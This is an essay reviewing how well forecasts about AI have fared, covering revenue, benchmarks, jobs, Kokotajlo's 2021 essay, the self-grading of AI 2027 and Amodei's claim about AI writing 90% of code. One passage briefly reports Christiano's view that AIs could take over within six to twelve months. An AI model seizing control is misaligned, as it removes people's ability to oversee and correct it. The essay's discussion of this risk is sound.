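The AI Digest's forecasters were close on benchmarks but underestimated revenue by a factor of nearly two. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion.

The survey gave respondents an out-of-date starting revenue figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI calculated that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, so even from the correct starting figure they would have forecast at most $19.2 billion. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

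Superforecasters made a similar mistake about 2026. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of the year, but by Todd's count the two had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* was too low, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The only one of Todd's own forecasts that may turn out too high is $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026.

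Forecasts that assumed slow procurement would limit AI sales were too low. But programmers and a few enthusiastic firms can generate a great deal of revenue while most offices work much as before, so a forecaster could have greatly underestimated revenue and still been right about how long hospitals take to reorganise.

### Jobs, growth and public opinion

Forecasts of slow economic effects have done well so far. Todd, like most forecasters, expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't had any. People with short timelines made the same prediction, so its success is weak evidence of which side understands institutions better.

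The AI Digest's forecasters overestimated how much the public would care about AI. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. Some forecast more than 5% because they thought AI would disrupt the job market.

Forecasts of AI use at work have a mixed record. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. The figure was 5.7%, so they underestimated it again. Todd also forecast 12% by 2027. Harvard's tracker, which measures something similar, put generative AI at 5.3% of work hours in August 2026. If the measures are comparable, use has hardly grown since 2025, and growth would have to speed up a lot for Todd to be right.

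Christiano expected AI to bring large revenues and faster economic growth before it became dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months. If he is right, AI companies' sales and investment have provided the early warning he predicted, but economic growth has not.

### Kokotajlo's 2021 essay

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year forecast, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. His predictions about the technology were very close. He foresaw popular chatbots, training runs that cost more than $100 million, American limits on chip exports, and systems that got better answers by working through a problem in many steps.

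Kokotajlo also expected AI to make propaganda and censorship so effective that the internet would split into separate territories, each with its own ideology. People do use AI to make propaganda, but nothing on that scale has happened. He has conceded that he predicted AI's social effects poorly.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021, understandably found society harder to forecast than AI models. He could extend trends in computing power and test scores, but he had no comparable trend for how people would react to persuasive machines. The essay is also famous because so much of it came true. Many other people made predictions about 2026 that year, and nobody has gone back to check the ones that were wrong, so the essay's accuracy may not be typical.

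### The grading of AI 2027

*AI 2027* contains many more numerical predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, compared its pace with reality in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when they published the scenario in April 2025, and in the scenario the leading company reaches $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached that value in October, so the increase took about six months instead of two, roughly a third of the predicted pace.

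In February 2026, they concluded that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's speed. Scores on the software-repair test were well behind the scenario, while OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion rather than the predicted $18 billion. They judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on pace, including one that AI personal assistants would appear in mid-2025 but struggle to get widespread use. Even the best-known short-timeline scenario therefore got some credit for expecting slow adoption.

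The 65% figure depends on choices the authors had to make. It is an average across categories of prediction, and a plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%. METR's estimates of how long a programming task AI can complete were growing at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on which curve counts as the prediction. The authors had published a curve that contained an error.

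Their estimate has since risen. It was about 75% in July, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 70 to 90% in August. In February they had found that AI was speeding up AI research less than they had predicted. By November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that this speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario.

### Ninety percent of the code

In March 2025, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He didn't specify whose code. He said programmers would still have to decide what a program was for and how to design it.

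The six months ended in September 2025. In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said the prediction had come true at Anthropic and for some users of its models. It had clearly not come true across the industry. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, only 14% of respondents used AI agents at work every day, which is hard to reconcile with AI writing 90% of all code. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard, marks the prediction as missed. That seems fair if "code" means all code, as most listeners would have assumed.

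Amodei complained to Patel that many people had thought he was predicting the end of 90% of software engineering jobs. AI writing 90% of the code would fall far short of that. Suppose an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code, and AI takes over 90% of that work. The engineer saves at most 36% of the week, and the employer might use the time to build more software. Before the job disappeared, AI would have to write all the code and then do most of the engineer's other tasks from start to finish, and firms would have to decide that they wanted no more software than before.

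Amodei was partly responsible for people mistaking his figure for code for a figure for jobs. In the same talk, he said that AI would eventually take over the rest of a programmer's job. Two months later, he warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. His prediction about code was right for the most eager adopters of AI but too early for the industry as a whole, and it was no guide to employment.

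### What the two sides expect by 2029

In July 2025, people from both camps attended a workshop to identify strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. That November, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, another of the scenario's authors. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, wrote the first draft.

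In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they use "strong AGI" for AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply. They agreed on several predictions:

- By 2027 or 2028, a single AI system might beat the best humans on every benchmark that the leading companies were then reporting.
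- Strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Early that year, the world would probably look basically as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently.
- Even at the end of 2029, an AI that couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website would not surprise any of them much.
- Until strong AGI arrives, AI will spread gradually, and automating part of AI research will speed up the whole only moderately, because something else will become the bottleneck.

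Thirteen months later, the prediction about benchmarks looks likely to hold, and so far people still do most jobs. The prediction about new science already looks doubtful. OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes solution less than a year after the statement came out, and according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems in mathematics by October. Someone could still defend the prediction by arguing that mathematics isn't science or that people had posed the questions, though few readers in 2025 would have expected it to need that defence.

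METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing at twice its old rate is also hard to reconcile with the word "moderately", because AI still can't do much of a researcher's job.

The two sides no longer agree about strong AGI. At the time of the statement, the median dates of Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland were 2030, 2033 and 2035, all later than their medians when they published the scenario. Lifland's group now gives roughly even odds that AI of about that level will exist before 2028. If it does, the group's 2025 shift to later dates was a mistake, and part of what the two sides had agreed on was wrong too.

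Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework will have failed if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within ten years of their statement. That is a clear test, but the result could take until 2035. They also expect people to outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

If an AI company fully automated its research, the result could separate the two views sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory alone, because developers need feedback from the real world. It would count heavily against their view if the company's progress then sped up dramatically without wider deployment, and against *AI 2027* if progress hardly changed because the company lacked real-world data.

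The size of the gap between test scores and useful work would also help show which side is right. Both sides think there is a gap, but the *AI 2027* team expects some research benchmarks to be a good guide to when AI can automate AI research. In Epoch AI's staff-work tests, no model met the employee standard on any task, which favours Narayanan and Kapoor on that point for now. The signatories promised to keep working together on measurements that would tell the two futures apart.

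### How much weight the record can bear

The tournament's four AI benchmark results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because they all happened as a result of rapid improvement in language models. Specialists gave each result between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did, so together the results favour the specialists' view of AI by perhaps 3 to 1. Multiplying the ratios would give about 65 to 1, but only if the results were independent. Todd's newer cases mostly reflect the same improvement.

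They also come from an unusual period. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. If progress had slowed again, he might well have written that everyone had overestimated AI.

Most of the people grading these forecasts have a stake in the result. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own scenario. All three reported mistakes that made them look worse, which is somewhat reassuring. The anonymous scorecard is biased toward failed forecasts, because it covers the "loudest" predictions, which are probably wrong more often than most. By September, it listed only one of five settled forecasts as correct.

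Scorers have a lot of freedom in judging vague predictions. OpenAI head Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and the scorecard marks this as a miss. But Lifland and Kokotajlo, who had written that AIs would "function more like employees" in 2025, judged themselves fairly accurate.

Even professionals struggle with broad questions about society. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what share of panellists would say in 2030 that events most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average expert answered 23%. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that the institute first reported this figure as the probability of rapid progress, and corrected the wording after readers objected.

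Accuracy on short-term questions may also not carry over to longer-term ones. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions was almost unrelated to how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. A superforecaster who was wrong about the Mathematical Olympiad could still be right about the economy in 2035.

Narrower questions about society would help. The institute's panel has forecast the share of new hires at 15 large technology companies with at most a year's experience. That share was 15% in both 2019 and 2023, and had fallen to 7% by the time of the survey. The median expert expects it to stay near 7% until 2040. Anyone will be able to check the number, but they won't be able to tell from it whether AI caused the low hiring, which some of the panel attribute to the wider economy.
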